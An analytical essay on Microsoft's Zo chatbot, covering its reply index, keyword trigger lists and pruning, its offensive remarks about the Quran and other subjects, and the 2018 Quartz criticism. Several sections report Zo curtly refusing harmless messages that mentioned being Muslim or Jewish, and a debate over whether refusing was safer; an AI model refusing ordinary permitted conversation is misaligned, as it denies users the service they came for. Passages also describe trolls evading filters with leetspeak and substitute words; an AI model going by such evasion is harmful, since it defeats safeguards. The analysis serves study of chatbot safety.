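# Microsoft's Zo chatbot: its offensive remarks, its topic filters and the criticism that it refused too much

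## What Zo was and how it chose its replies

Zo was an English-language social chatbot, designed for open-ended, friendly conversation rather than for completing tasks. Microsoft ran it from 2016 to 2019 on messaging apps such as Kik and Facebook Messenger, and more than a million people chatted with it. Microsoft had withdrawn its predecessor, Tay, which posted racist messages on Twitter within hours of its release. To avoid a repeat, Zo's developers tried to steer it away from politics, religion and other sensitive subjects. Critics faulted Zo both for offensive remarks and for refusing too much. In 2017 it told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was "very violent". In 2018 the writer Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin argued in the Quartz article *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* that Zo's refusals were also harmful, because they turned away people who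 merely mentioned being Muslim or Jewish. Both complaints stem from how Zo chose its replies.

### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay was meant to learn more from people's language the more they talked to it (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Pranksters, many of them from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, repeatedly started offensive conversations with Tay, and it picked up their language. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism*, Twitter users soon had it denying the Holocaust, calling for lynching and promoting Adolf Hitler. Microsoft took it down after sixteen hours.

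Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised on 25 March. He wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack", which he did not explain. Stuart-Ulin later pointed to two features of the design: Tay absorbed new material immediately, and it had a "repeat after me" function that let users dictate tweets word for word. That function cannot explain every offensive reply, since Tay also said the Holocaust was made up when simply asked whether it had happened. Tay did have some topic filters. On a few subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner at the hands of New York police in 2014, it gave canned replies, which staff had written in advance. Zo's developers later used this method much more extensively.

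Microsoft already had a successful social chatbot in China, Xiaoice, and Lee wrote that its popularity had prompted the company to try something similar in a very different culture. Vanian saw this difference as one reason Tay failed. Xiaoice had learned from a heavily censored web, where the authorities had already removed much of the offensive material. Nobody had done the same on Twitter, so the developers of the next English-language bot would have to filter out such material themselves.

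Lee said Tay would return once Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. Tay came back online by accident during a test on 30 March, posted about smoking marijuana, and went offline again. Microsoft's next public English-language chatbot was Zo.

### Launch, platforms and closure

The blog MSPoweruser reported on 5 December 2016 that Microsoft was testing Zo on Kik. *Microsoft Debuts Another Wise-Cracking Chatbot* (Vanian, 2016) relayed the company's explanation that Zo was part of its research on "new conversation models". The company formally introduced Zo on 13 December. Microsoft (2016) described it as a social chatbot built on the same technology as Xiaoice and Rinna, Xiaoice's Japanese counterpart, and announced plans to bring it to Skype and Facebook Messenger. A longer Microsoft article on the same event promised that Zo had "strong checks and balances in place to protect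 her from exploitation", and a spokesperson used nearly the same phrase to Quartz in 2018. The wording is understandable after Tay, but the promise did not cover people whom the bot might insult or turn away.

According to the December article, Zo had already reached more than 100,000 people in the United States, and its longest conversation had lasted 1,229 turns over nearly ten hours. That audience seems large for a bot the press had discovered only the week before. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024), the fullest description of Zo, dates the launch to October 2016. A quiet start two months before the announcement would reconcile the dates.

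Zo's age also varies with the source. Brinkman and Grudin describe the character as a hip woman of 21. In its first week, Zo gave its age as 22 to an IDG News Service reporter (TechCentral.ie, *Microsoft's new Zo chatbot dodges politics, doesn't always make sense*, 2016). BuzzFeed News called it a bot for teens. Stuart-Ulin likened its manner to a stereotypical 13-year-old's and judged the face on its website to be about 14. These accounts do not all conflict, since a 21-year-old character can have a teenage audience. But the age of Zo's users matters when judging its refusals, because a curt brush-off to a 14-year-old is different from one to an adult.

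Reporters immediately tested Zo's checks and balances. Dina Bass of Bloomberg asked whether Donald Trump, then president-elect, was racist, and Zo answered that "that kinda language is just not a good look". When she asked whether Hillary Clinton was a crook, Zo replied that politics was "something you're not supposed to casually discuss". It also refused to discuss Brexit or Black Lives Matter. After four refusals, Bass let Zo choose the subject, and it chose the question of who invented the first pickle.

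Bass's questions about Trump and Clinton were provocations of the kind an online troll might send. According to TechCentral.ie, the IDG reporter only casually mentioned Trump's conversation with the leader of Taiwan, and Zo still replied that it wasn't interested in discussing politics. So within days of Zo's public debut, there was evidence that mentioning a subject could trigger a refusal, whatever the user meant to say about it.

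Zo spread from Kik to Messenger, Skype, Twitter and the group-chat app GroupMe. Its longest single session lasted 2,791 turns over almost 24 hours, according to Shum, He and Li's *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018). Microsoft closed Zo in stages in 2019. It stopped posting on Instagram, Twitter and Facebook on 1 March, and stopped chatting on Twitter, Skype and Kik on 7 March. It closed on Facebook and on Samsung phones on the AT&T network on 19 July, and on GroupMe on 7 September. Brinkman and Grudin put the end in "early 2019", which fits only the March dates.

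### How a message became a reply

Microsoft disclosed little about its chatbots' design while they were running. When BuzzFeed News asked in 2016 how Tay worked, the company answered that this was "part of the special sauce". Most public information about how Zo worked comes from an insider account by Brinkman and Grudin. Donald Brinkman lists a Microsoft affiliation, and the paper is mainly a study of 2,000 users' chat logs, which only the company held. The team had finished most of the analysis by the end of 2018, but management postponed publication, and the paper appeared in January 2024. Zo no longer runs, so outsiders cannot check the paper's figures against it. In its favour, the account does not promote the system, since Brinkman and Grudin call the architecture "byzantine" and complain at length about the expense of policing it.

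When a user sent an ordinary message, such as "hello, how are you", Zo first classified it and assigned it to one of four kinds of processor, which determined the reply.

- Chat processors handled general conversation on a broad range of topics. They used machine learning to find or generate a suitable reply.
- Block processors detected problematic messages and returned a canned reply to deflect the conversation. A user who set off blocks repeatedly got a timeout, a period in which Zo stopped answering.
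- Editorial processors recognised common, harmless questions such as "how old are you?" and returned canned replies that reinforced Zo's personality.
- Skills processors ran games and other structured exchanges, such as one called "Emoji That Song". The team released a new skill every week and advertised the phrases that started it on social media.

Zo routed a greeting like "hello, how are you" to chat, where it drew on a reply index of more than 80 million pairs, each a statement and a response to it. Engineers had scraped the pairs from public discussion forums, removed personal information and paraphrased the text to disguise its source. (Microsoft told BuzzFeed News in 2017 that Zo's personality also came from "some private chats", which Brinkman and Grudin do not mention.) Zo searched the index using Microsoft's search engine, Bing, with layers of machine learning on top. The search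 returned pairs whose statements matched or resembled the greeting. A machine-learning model ranked these pairs, and Zo sent the response from the top-ranked one.

When Zo appeared to have an opinion in such an exchange, it was sending a reworded version of something a stranger had once written in answer to a similar remark. Some users found this so convincing that they refused to believe they were talking to a program and insisted that an army of people was typing the answers. The method could also fail badly, because the top-ranked pair was only the best one available. Zo opened its chat with the IDG reporter by asking whether they preferred backpacking overseas or visiting a theme park. The reporter asked Zo the same question, and it replied "I love you".

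Zo's chat processors could generate replies as well as retrieve them. Microsoft told Quartz that Zo used neural networks, including long short-term memory networks, which process sequences such as sentences. Brinkman and Grudin do not say how often Zo generated a reply rather than retrieving one. Outsiders can only infer which method produced any particular remark captured in a user's screenshot.

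Zo also kept almost no memory of earlier turns. It stored only a few keywords, such as names and colours, which the system could add to later searches to make the results more relevant. In this it seems to have differed from XiaoIce, Microsoft's Chinese chatbot. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) describes a dialogue manager, a component that tracks the state of the conversation and uses it to choose which part of the program should answer next. Zo could say it adored a musician in one message and hated the same musician a little later, because the two responses came from different strangers. Because Zo stored so little, a filter also had little to use beyond the latest message.

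### Pruning the index and listing the triggers

Brinkman and Grudin describe two safeguards, which acted at different points. The first was pruning, and it changed what Zo had available to say.

Staff first pruned pairs to make Zo more consistent. An editorial team chose some fixed traits for Zo, such as its favourite foods and music, and staff then removed pairs that contradicted those traits and boosted pairs that supported them. The team later pruned for safety as well, across subjects that included politics, sexuality, drugs, violence and religion. It wanted a bot that entertained people without "embarrassing gaffes".

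It is hard to tell how thorough the pruning was. Brinkman and Grudin list politics among the pruned subjects, but a few lines earlier they list it, alongside food and travel, among the things Zo could talk about "authentically". Pruning probably reduced the material on these subjects without eliminating it. The size of the index alone makes that plausible. If one pair in a hundred touched on religion, an invented figure, that would be 800,000 pairs, and a clean-up that caught 99 per cent of them would leave 8,000.

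Because Zo looked for similar statements as well as identical ones, it could also use a response to answer something its writer never had in mind. Suppose a forum user asked what people thought of mosquitoes and somebody answered "can't stand them". An editor removing material about religion or race would have no reason to delete that pair. But if the search matched it to a question about an ethnic group, the answer would become a slur.

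The second safeguard was the trigger list, the words and phrases that made Zo give a prepared response instead of ordinary chat. Because of Tay, the engineering and operations teams watched conversations in near real time for topics that were causing trouble and built countermeasures as they went. The list "quickly grew" to more than 100,000 entries in over a dozen general categories. Bass's first two questions may have matched entries in different categories, since Zo objected to the language of the question about Trump and to the subject of the question about Clinton.

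A list that grows this way reflects the problems its makers have already seen. Many of those problems came from trolls, who studied the triggers to find ways around them. Users of 4chan and 8chan eventually organised a campaign against Zo, as they had against Tay. Some users wrote in leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits or symbols, so that "weed" becomes "w33d" and no longer matches the entry on the list. Others agreed on innocent words to use in place of blocked ones. The developers responded by writing more elaborate rules by hand, and members of a private 4chan group worked out that Zo was also reading messages backwards to check for hidden meanings.

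Ambiguous words gave the team as much work as disguised ones did. Brinkman and Grudin list "sausage", "bang", "shoot" and "weed" among many terms with both innocent and objectionable uses. One of their examples of a troll's message is "Do you shoot up heroin?" "Shoot me a text when you get home" uses the same verb but is harmless. Blocking "shoot" by itself makes Zo refuse both messages, while leaving it off the list may well let Zo answer both. Longer entries help a little. Blocking "shoot up" catches only the first message, but it also catches "they shoot up so fast at that age", said about somebody's children.

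"Weed" is harder still. A filter can use the surrounding words to tell whether a message is about gardening or cannabis, but identifying the subject as cannabis does not show whether the user is baiting the bot, joking, or worried about a brother who smokes too much. Each of these calls for a different answer. The team responded to such terms with what Brinkman and Grudin call "more sophisticated contextual analysis", but Zo's memory was so limited that the context was mostly a single line of text. If a user described her garden for ten messages and used "weed" in the eleventh, the filter would have little or no information about the garden.

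### Missed remarks and mistaken refusals

Such a system can fail in two ways. A missed remark, or false negative, is an offensive or off-limits reply that the filters failed to stop, such as Zo's comment on the Quran. A mistaken refusal, or false positive, is a refusal to engage with a harmless message, such as Zo's brush-off to a user who mentioned a bar mitzvah.

An offensive remark from the index could reach a user only if both safeguards failed in the same exchange. The user's message had to contain nothing that triggered a block, and the top-ranked pair had to be one that the editors had overlooked or had no reason to remove. Brinkman and Grudin describe no further check on the finished reply before Zo sent it. A mistaken refusal required only that one entry on the list match a word in a harmless message. Zo then refused without using the reply index, even if it held a good answer.

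The team could adjust the balance between these errors more easily than it could reduce both. Each new trigger stopped some remarks that would otherwise have been missed, but it also made Zo refuse every innocent message containing the word. Pruning left Zo with less to say on the pruned subjects. It did not cause such refusals, but removing a trigger later would not by itself have produced a good conversation about religion. Better reading of context could in principle have reduced both kinds of error, but it was the hardest of the three methods to build.

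Microsoft was also more likely to hear about missed offensive remarks than about harmless messages that were blocked. Users could screenshot a missed remark, and trolls worked hard to get one because it would embarrass the company. The monitoring existed to catch such remarks. A user who mentioned her religion and got a canned reply had less to show, and in the logs the exchange would have looked like a correct block. Microsoft told Quartz that the team reviewed concerns users raised, but that depended on users bothering to complain when the chatbot changed the subject.

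## The 2017 remarks about the Quran and Osama bin Laden

In early July 2017, less than seven months after Zo's formal launch, BuzzFeed News reported two replies that Zo had given, without being tricked, on subjects Microsoft had programmed it to avoid. One described the Quran as "very violent", and the other commented on the capture of Osama bin Laden.

### The exchange

BuzzFeed News published screenshots of the chat, and Neowin's *Shades of Tay* transcribed the text. The reporter typed only the name of Sarah Palin, the Republican vice-presidential candidate in 2008. Zo replied, "people can say some awful things when talking politics so i don't discuss". This looks like a canned reply, and it kept Zo off the subject as intended.

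Next the reporter asked, "What do you think about healthcare?" In its fourth message of the conversation, Zo answered, "The far majority practise it peacefully but the quaran is very violent."

The reporter also sent a message containing only bin Laden's name. According to BuzzFeed News, Zo replied that his capture "came after years of intelligence gathering under more than one administration". Neowin quotes the reply as "years of intelligence gather under more than one administration lead to that capture", and BuzzFeed News probably corrected the grammar to fit its own sentence. Both versions are wrong about the capture, since American forces killed bin Laden in 2011.

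The remark about the Quran was the worse of the two because it condemned the holy book of more than a billion people. The one about bin Laden was bland, and few readers would have objected if a person had said it. It counts as a remark the filters missed because Zo was supposed to avoid politics altogether.

### What Microsoft said

Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that such replies were rare for Zo and that it had taken action to eliminate them. It also said it was pretty happy with Zo's progress and planned to keep the bot running. Some outlets made the fix sound more complete than Microsoft's statement did. Entrepreneur's *Microsoft's 'Zo' Chatbot Picked Up Some Offensive Habits* reported Microsoft's claim that the errors "have now been corrected", and Business Standard used the word "rectified" in its headline, *Microsoft's chatbot 'Zo' calls Quran 'very violent', rectified* (2017). Microsoft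 did not say publicly what it had changed.

Microsoft's claim that such replies were "rare" is also hard to assess without a figure. *ChatGPT and Chat History* (Grudin, 2023) puts Zo's lifetime total at 100 million exchanges. If, hypothetically, one reply in 100,000 was as bad as the one about the Quran, Zo would have sent a thousand such replies. They could have been rare, as Microsoft said, and still have reached many people.

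The company added that it had seen no coordinated attempt to corrupt Zo like the one that led to Tay's withdrawal. This is hard to reconcile with Brinkman and Grudin's account of a six-day attack in which more than 900 people, coordinating through 4chan and 8chan, sent Zo almost 200,000 messages before the team repelled them. Brinkman and Grudin give no date for the attack, but they write that Tay's withdrawal had come "earlier in the year", which suggests 2016. Microsoft may have meant only that no coordinated campaign produced the replies BuzzFeed News had found. The evidence supports that narrower claim, since a single reporter got those replies with ordinary messages.

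Microsoft said it objected to the replies because they wouldn't encourage someone to keep engaging with the bot. That reason leaves out the people such remarks insult, and it may not hold for every user. Brinkman and Grudin found users who enjoyed drawing Zo into arguments about controversial topics, and a group of alt-right trolls who got excited when Zo seemed racist. Those trolls were among the more engaged users in the study, so if engagement is the standard, an anti-Muslim remark sent to one of them counts as a success.

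### How the remarks could have got through

Microsoft never published a diagnosis, so outsiders can only infer the cause from what they know of Zo's design.

The wording of the Quran remark suggests that Zo retrieved it from the reply index. The "it" in "practise it peacefully" must mean Islam, which the reporter had not mentioned. The sentence would make sense as a forum user's answer to "What do you think about Islam?", a hypothetical question that differs from the reporter's by one word. A search for similar statements could easily have matched the two questions. The match would have been even more likely if editors removing political material had already deleted the better answers about healthcare.

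Another possible explanation involves Zo's limited memory. If the system carried the name "Sarah Palin" over into the search about healthcare, the results may have included more political arguments, some of them about Islam. Raw Story's *Microsoft 'Zo' chatbot smears Qur'an as 'very violent'* (2017) came close to this explanation, noting that Zo seemed to conflate either healthcare or Palin with Islam.

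Zo could also generate text, so it may have composed the sentence itself. The misspelling "quaran" doesn't rule this out, because a neural network trained on people's writing can reproduce their spelling mistakes. If Zo did compose the sentence, editors could not have removed it by deleting an entry from an index of responses.

However Zo produced the remark, the trigger list was poorly suited to stopping it, because "What do you think about healthcare?" contains nothing about religion. Microsoft could have blocked "healthcare" as a political subject, since Congress was then fighting over the repeal of the Affordable Care Act. That would have stopped this remark by luck, but it would also have kept a nurse from talking to Zo about her job. Zo might still have given the same response to an unrelated question, such as "What do you think about Fridays?"

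The remaining safeguards were pruning and a check on the reply itself. If the sentence was in the index, pruning should have removed it, since religion and violence were both on the list of subjects to clean up. The editors may have missed it because of the misspelling, since a search for "Quran" and "Koran" would not have found "quaran". This is a guess, because Brinkman and Grudin do not say how the editors looked for pairs to delete, but a misspelling is easy to miss among 80 million pairs.

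Zo seems to have had no check on finished replies, although the technique was already familiar. *Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018) describes wordfilter, a publicly available program for Twitter bots that rejects a draft tweet if any part of it matches a listed string. Such a check would have caught the remark only if its list included "quaran" or a word such as "violent". Listing "violent" would also have blocked the reply "that film was too violent for me".

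The bin Laden reply differs because the user's message contained the sensitive term. One entry on the trigger list could have blocked it, much as something evidently blocked Palin's name. The entry may have been missing, since the team added many triggers only after a subject had caused trouble. Or the system may have treated the message like a celebrity's name. Users often asked Zo about musicians and athletes, and when a message contains only a name, a classifier has little to distinguish "Osama bin Laden" from "Nicki Minaj".

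This reply also reads like half of somebody else's conversation. "That capture" refers to a remark nobody had made in this chat, and "more than one administration" sounds like part of the old argument over whether George W. Bush or Barack Obama deserved the credit. As with the Quran remark, a neural network could have produced the sentence instead. But here Microsoft could have prevented a repeat by adding bin Laden's name to the list, even without knowing which method produced the reply.

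Tay's users had fed it racist material, but the BuzzFeed News reporter gave Zo no opinion about Islam to repeat. Entrepreneur's phrase about "picked up" habits therefore suits Tay better than Zo. Microsoft said that Zo's personality came partly from private chats, so its users may have contributed some material, but there is no sign that anyone planted these two replies. Microsoft could point to an attack after Tay, but the most likely source of Zo's replies was material that the company had gathered itself.

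### Was Zo racist?

Raw Story's headline called the episode Microsoft's "second racist bot debacle". Mills (2017), in *Why are Microsoft's chatbots all assholes?*, judged the healthcare answer nonsensical, wrong and "painfully insensitive". Lifehacker Australia was milder, writing that the chat "didn't get nearly as ugly as Tay". That comparison is fair, because Tay had called for the killing of entire ethnic groups.

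All these articles relied on BuzzFeed News, whose published evidence was a short exchange with two relevant replies. Raw Story also wrongly attributed BuzzFeed News's phrase "rogue activity" to Microsoft. Nobody reported asking Zo the healthcare question many times, or comparing its replies about Islam with its replies about Christianity. The evidence shows that Zo could answer an unrelated question with an anti-Muslim generalisation, but not how often it did so or whether it treated Muslims worse than other groups.

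Zo's remark about the Quran did not reveal a view it held, just as Zo did not love the IDG reporter who had asked it about theme parks.

But a Muslim 15-year-old who asked the question about healthcare could not have known that the answer might originally have come from a different discussion. She would have seen a friendly chatbot from one of the world's largest companies bring up her religion unprompted and call its scripture violent. The concession that most people "practise it peacefully" makes this worse, if anything, because it makes the sentence sound like a considered opinion.

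Some of Zo's users would have found such a message hard to dismiss. Brinkman and Grudin describe users who talked to Zo about depression, body image and social anxiety. Many appeared to be young and isolated, though the researchers had no data on age. These users often reacted strongly when Zo seemed to insult them or to lack empathy. Brinkman and Grudin don't report how any of them responded to a remark about religion, but they show that Zo's words could hurt people even though the program had no intent behind them.

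### Windows and spyware

A few weeks later, Zo embarrassed Microsoft by criticizing Windows. According to NTD, a user asked whether Windows 10 was good, and Zo answered with an old programmers' joke, "It's not a bug, Its a feature!", which it attributed to Windows 8. When the user asked why, Zo said, "Because it's Windows latest attempt at Spyware." The technology site Slashdot found the exchange, and Rob Price of Tech Insider verified it.

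Other people soon collected more. techpartner.news' *Microsoft's new chatbot Zo has gone rogue, slams Windows 10* suggested that trolls had turned Zo against Microsoft, but the replies it listed can be explained without trolls. Zo said in one chat that it was still on Windows 7, and told Mashable in another that it ran Windows 10 on its gaming PC. It also told Mashable "Linux > Windows". These replies sound like posts by different computer owners on a forum, as one would expect if they came from the index.

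The Epoch Times later asked Zo the same question about Windows 10, and it replied that "it kinda gets old talking about the family biz all the time", which sounds canned. When the tester then asked about Windows XP, Zo said, "Best Windows yet." The team seems to have added a trigger for Windows 10 but not for XP, although nobody outside Microsoft can confirm this.

Such a patch was practical because people who drew out insults about Windows usually mentioned Windows first. It also took little away from users, who lose very little when a chatbot won't discuss an operating system. The Quran remark was harder to prevent this way because the user had not mentioned religion, and a block on religion would turn away people for whom it was part of everyday life.

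Zo's replies about Windows were awkward for Microsoft but harmless to almost everyone else. Whether a remark is unacceptable depends partly on who is responsible for the bot and where it runs. In the same summer, the Chinese company Tencent took down XiaoBing, a chatbot developed by Microsoft, after it said that its "China dream is to go to America" (Darrow, 2017, *Uh Oh*), a remark an American user would hardly have noticed.

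### "Choctaw"

Schlesinger and colleagues recorded a stranger failure on Facebook Messenger in September 2017. They told Zo how much they loved A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian group that blends hip-hop with First Nations sounds. Zo said it hadn't heard of the band, so they asked it to look the band up. They were impressed that Zo was still on the topic a few turns later. But when they asked what it thought, mistyping the question as "what did you thing?", Zo replied only "Choctaw".

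The band's members descend from the Cayuga and Ojibway peoples, whose lands lie in what is now Ontario. The Choctaw come from southeastern North America. Schlesinger and colleagues suggest that Zo associated the conversation with Indigenous nations and named one. They call the answer racist because it "flattens the differences between thousands of indigenous nations".

Their explanation is also an inference, but it fits what Brinkman and Grudin later disclosed about Zo's memory. If the system had kept "tribe" as a keyword and added it to the search for a vague, misspelled question, it might have found a forum exchange in which one person asked another which tribe they belonged to, and "Choctaw" would be a good answer to that. An Ojibway fan could easily read Zo's answer as a familiar insult, that one tribe is much like another, even if "racist" may seem a strong word for a one-word non sequitur.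 A user who knew nothing about the band might have taken the reply for gibberish.

The researchers also noticed that Zo could identify a large number of white, male electronic bands but struggled to identify many Black hip-hop artists. They report this as an impression from their own chats and give no counts. If this was true of the index generally, bad matches would have been more common for some users than for others. When an index contains almost no talk about an artist, the top-ranked pair may share only a stray word with the question.

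A list of offensive words would not have caught this reply, and an editor pruning the index would have had no reason to delete it, because "Choctaw" is the name of a people. A filter that looked for the word in users' messages would also have failed, since the researchers never typed it. A check on outgoing replies could have blocked the name, but it would also have stopped Zo from saying "Choctaw" to a Choctaw user who wanted to talk about home.

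## The refusals that Quartz criticised in 2018

Zo's blocks also stopped it from talking to Muslim and Jewish users who merely mentioned their religion. Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin described these refusals in a July 2018 Quartz essay, after checking in on Zo periodically for more than a year.

### What Stuart-Ulin typed

She tested Zo informally by chatting with it on Messenger and Kik, and published screenshots from around July 2017 and from May to July 2018. She liked some things about the bot. It was fluent in memes, and it usually responded warmly to a short sentence containing the word "mother".

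In one test, she compared Zo's replies to two messages that differed by three words. When she wrote "I get bullied sometimes", Zo answered, "ugh, i hate that that's happening to you. what happened?" When she wrote "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim", Zo's replies included "so i really have no interest in chatting about religion" and "For the last time, pls stop talking politics..its getting super old". Zo had many similar canned replies. It answered another mention of being Muslim with "Ugh, pass…" and an emoji with crossed arms.

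Zo reacted the same way to Jewish subjects. When Stuart-Ulin told Zo that a song it had just sent her had "played at my bar mitzvah", it dismissed the remark, but it answered "We have church on Sunday" with a casual "sure, but I have to go to work after". Quartz also lists Arabs, the Middle East and any big-name American politician among the subjects Zo rejected. For most of the year, Zo reacted badly to the names of Iraq and Iran, even in a greeting.

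If she kept returning to such a subject, Zo left the conversation, once saying "like im better than u bye". This was probably the start of a timeout. "For the last time" may have been part of the same escalation. It makes sense as a reply to a troll who has tried many times, but not to somebody explaining why she gets bullied.

Shortly after Stuart-Ulin asked Microsoft for comment in July 2018, Zo began trying to change the subject when she typed "Jews" or "Arabs", though it still left the conversation in the end. The other triggers she had described worked as before. The timing suggests that her questions prompted the change, but the team edited Zo's triggers all the time, so it could be a coincidence.

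### Context, equality and contempt

Stuart-Ulin accused Zo of "censorship without context", and her two messages about bullying are good evidence for this. Zo responded kindly to bullying but rebuked the user when the message added "for being Muslim". One pair of messages can't show how regularly this happened, but the IDG reporter quoted by TechCentral.ie had met the same behaviour in December 2016 after casually mentioning Donald Trump. Brinkman and Grudin write that the team developed contextual analysis for words such as "shoot" and "weed". Either the team had not done this for "Muslim", or the analysis did not work. Stuart-Ulin also says that a flagged term overrode any amount of surrounding text, but she would have needed many more messages to establish that.

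The evidence that Zo treated religions unequally is weaker. The messages about the bar mitzvah and church differ in more than the religion, since one is about a song at a past celebration and the other is about weekend plans. A closer match for "We have church on Sunday" would be "We have synagogue on Saturday", and the message about bullying could be compared with "I get bullied sometimes for being Christian", but Quartz reports neither. If Zo had also refused the message about being Christian, the bullying example would show that Zo was bad at discussing anyone's religion.

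A proper test would put the names of several religions into the same fifty sentences. The tester would send each sentence from a fresh account, so that earlier blocks could not affect the reply, and would publish every result instead of selected screenshots.

Still, I would expect such a test to find some inequality, 

because Zo let the common word "church" through and stopped the much rarer "bar mitzvah". Stuart-Ulin noticed that nearly all the religions, races and places Zo rejected matched the trolling that Tay had failed to censor. A trigger list compiled from trolls' messages would contain many words for Jews and Muslims and few for Christians, because those were the groups the trolls attacked. Nobody at Microsoft had to think less of Judaism for a Jewish teenager to get a worse answer than a Christian one. The people whom trolls abused most would simply become the people Zo refused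 most.

Stuart-Ulin's most serious charge is that Microsoft was teaching young girls that contempt is an acceptable way to treat people. Zo's website introduced it as "AI with #friendgoals", and she imagines it responding with contempt to a Jewish girl who is nervous about her first bar mitzvah and to another girl whose classmates bully her for wearing a hijab. The screenshots prove that Zo was rude, but not that anyone learned rudeness from it, and Quartz quotes no user except Stuart-Ulin. Interviews with users and logs showing whether people came back after a refusal would help test the claim. Brinkman and Grudin's evidence that lonely users reacted strongly to negative replies makes it likely that some felt hurt, but that is different from learning to hurt others.

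Microsoft was responsible for the rudeness of Zo's canned replies, whatever effect it had, because its staff wrote them. The remark about the Quran, by contrast, probably came from a stranger on a forum. Staff could also write polite replies. According to Brinkman and Grudin, Zo usually deflected sexually explicit messages politely, so a user who demanded nude pictures could get a more courteous answer than one who said she was Muslim.

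### Microsoft's answers

A Microsoft spokesperson told Quartz that Zo was an "incubation" to determine how social chatbots could be helpful, and that the company was doing this safely and respectfully. The spokesperson said that developing Zo's persona required "sensitivity to a multiplicity of perspectives and inclusivity by design", and that Microsoft designed the AI "to have agency to make choices", guided users towards topics Zo could handle better, and kept refining Zo's boundaries as the technology improved. The spokesperson added that machine learning, semantic models, rules and "real-time human injection" continued to reduce bias, over more than 100 million conversations.

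"Real-time human injection" probably refers to the staff who watched conversations and added countermeasures. The talk of agency is misleading, because when Zo blocked a topic, it sent a line that staff had written, and staff had made the choice. The remark about guiding users is more useful, since it amounts to an admission that Zo was not good at discussing religion. But "i really have no interest in chatting about religion" gives a bullied user no guidance.

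Microsoft declined to explain why Zo responded negatively to terms such as "bar mitzvah". It may have had a decent reason, since trolls studied the triggers and an explanation could have helped them. It also declined to say whether Zo would ever be able to discuss these topics. The following March, Microsoft began shutting Zo down.

In November 2018, Microsoft published guidelines for chatbot developers. Microsoft (2018) named Zo among the products whose lessons had shaped the guidelines, and advised that a bot for ordering pizza should avoid race, gender, religion and politics. That is sensible advice for a pizza bot, because customers can order without discussing those topics. Zo's main purpose was conversation, however, so refusing to talk meant withholding the service it offered.

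### Was refusing the safer choice?

The best defence of the blocks is that a brush-off was better than what Zo might otherwise have said. Without a block on "Muslim", the message about bullying would have gone to the reply index, where the top-ranked response might have been kind or might have come from somebody who thought the bullying was deserved. The Quran remark had already shown that pruning could not be relied on to remove such material.

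Distinguishing friendly messages from hostile ones is also hard. Stuart-Ulin compares "We're all Jews here" with "They're all Jews here", and concedes that even people can struggle to tell casual use from antisemitism. Trolls would have tried to exploit any exception. After Tay, Microsoft had good reason to start with a filter that was too broad.

Microsoft's training page *Design your bot so that it respects relevant cultural norms* also advises other developers to apply filters broadly and then alter them as they learn from users. Under this approach, mistaken refusals are meant to be temporary. But Zo had been public for more than a year and a half when Quartz published its essay, and mentioning a bar mitzvah still set off a block. Starting with broad filters only works if somebody later narrows them, and mistaken refusals were easy to overlook in the logs.

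Other developers continued to avoid these subjects after Zo closed. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) tested ways of making Facebook's chatbots safer, including avoiding topics such as politics and religion. *Assessing Political Prudence of Open-domain Chatbots* (2021) objected that a bot can discuss politics in a neutral and balanced way, and urged researchers to teach bots to do so. That was a reasonable goal for later systems, but Microsoft was probably right to keep Zo away from religion, because Zo could not keep a consistent opinion about a musician.

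Zo could have refused without being rude. One canned reply that Xu and colleagues used begins "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say" and thanks the user for sharing. A reply like this would have been just as safe as "Ugh, pass…" because it is just as predictable. It would have answered most of the complaint about contempt, but not the complaint about context, because a girl who mentioned her religion would get a stock apology, while one who left it out would still get sympathy and a question. Xu and colleagues also tried changing the subject to one of 1,087 safe topics, chosen at random, which would be an even worse response to someone describing bullying.

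Staff could instead have written a sympathetic reply to any mention of bullying and given it priority over the block on religion. But Zo would then also have replied sympathetically to "I get bullied for being a Nazi", and a troll could have shared a screenshot of the exchange. A more neutral reply, such as asking whether the user had someone to talk to, would have reduced that risk.

Refusing to discuss any religion would have answered the complaint about unequal treatment. But a rule that covers bar mitzvahs should also cover christenings, Christmas and Easter, so Zo would have told people who wished it a merry Christmas that it had no interest in chatting about religion. Jewish and Muslim users would not have benefited, since Zo would still have refused to discuss their religions.

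### The trouble with lists of words

A few months before the Quartz essay, Schlesinger and two colleagues published a broader argument against lists of blocked words. Although one of them, Kenton O'Hara, worked at Microsoft Research, they were discussing lists in general, not Zo's filter. Such lists were then the standard defence against racist language. After Tay's failure, developers of Twitter bots could hardly believe that Microsoft had apparently released Tay without one.

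Their main example is wordfilter, a program for Twitter bots that matches parts of words. This catches new variants of a slur but also innocent words. A list containing "homo" also rejects "homogenous", and one containing a four-letter slur for South Asians also rejects "Pakistan". Darius Kazemi, who wrote the program, defended this in Tiny Subversions' *New npm package for bot-makers* (2013). He couldn't keep up with new slang in compound words, so he was willing to lose a few good words to avoid missing bad ones. Schlesinger and colleagues reply that filtering out "Pakistan" makes "an entire country and diaspora invisible".

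Blocking harmless words matters more when the filter applies to users. When wordfilter discards a draft, the bot can tweet something else and nobody notices. Zo's trigger list applied to what users wrote, and a user born in Pakistan has no other name for the country. There is no evidence that Zo matched parts of words, but it too blocked harmless messages, such as mentions of "bar mitzvah", to keep out antisemites.

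Schlesinger and colleagues also argue that deleting words does not remove racism. They quote the novelist Gloria Naylor, who remembered Black people in her grandmother's living room using the n-word among themselves in a way that took away its power to degrade them. Naylor added that nobody there was naive enough to think the word would vanish from white minds if white people stopped saying it. The same word can therefore be abusive from one speaker and not from another, and people can express racism without using it. Zo's remark about the Quran, for example, contained no slur. Xu and colleagues similarly warn that a bot can produce an unsafe response using only safe words.

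Kazemi could fairly answer that he meant wordfilter only to keep his bots from tweeting slurs, not to end racism. Schlesinger and colleagues accept that removing words can be a partial solution. Their objection is stronger against a general-purpose bot like Zo, which they think should be able to handle subjects such as race and injustice well.

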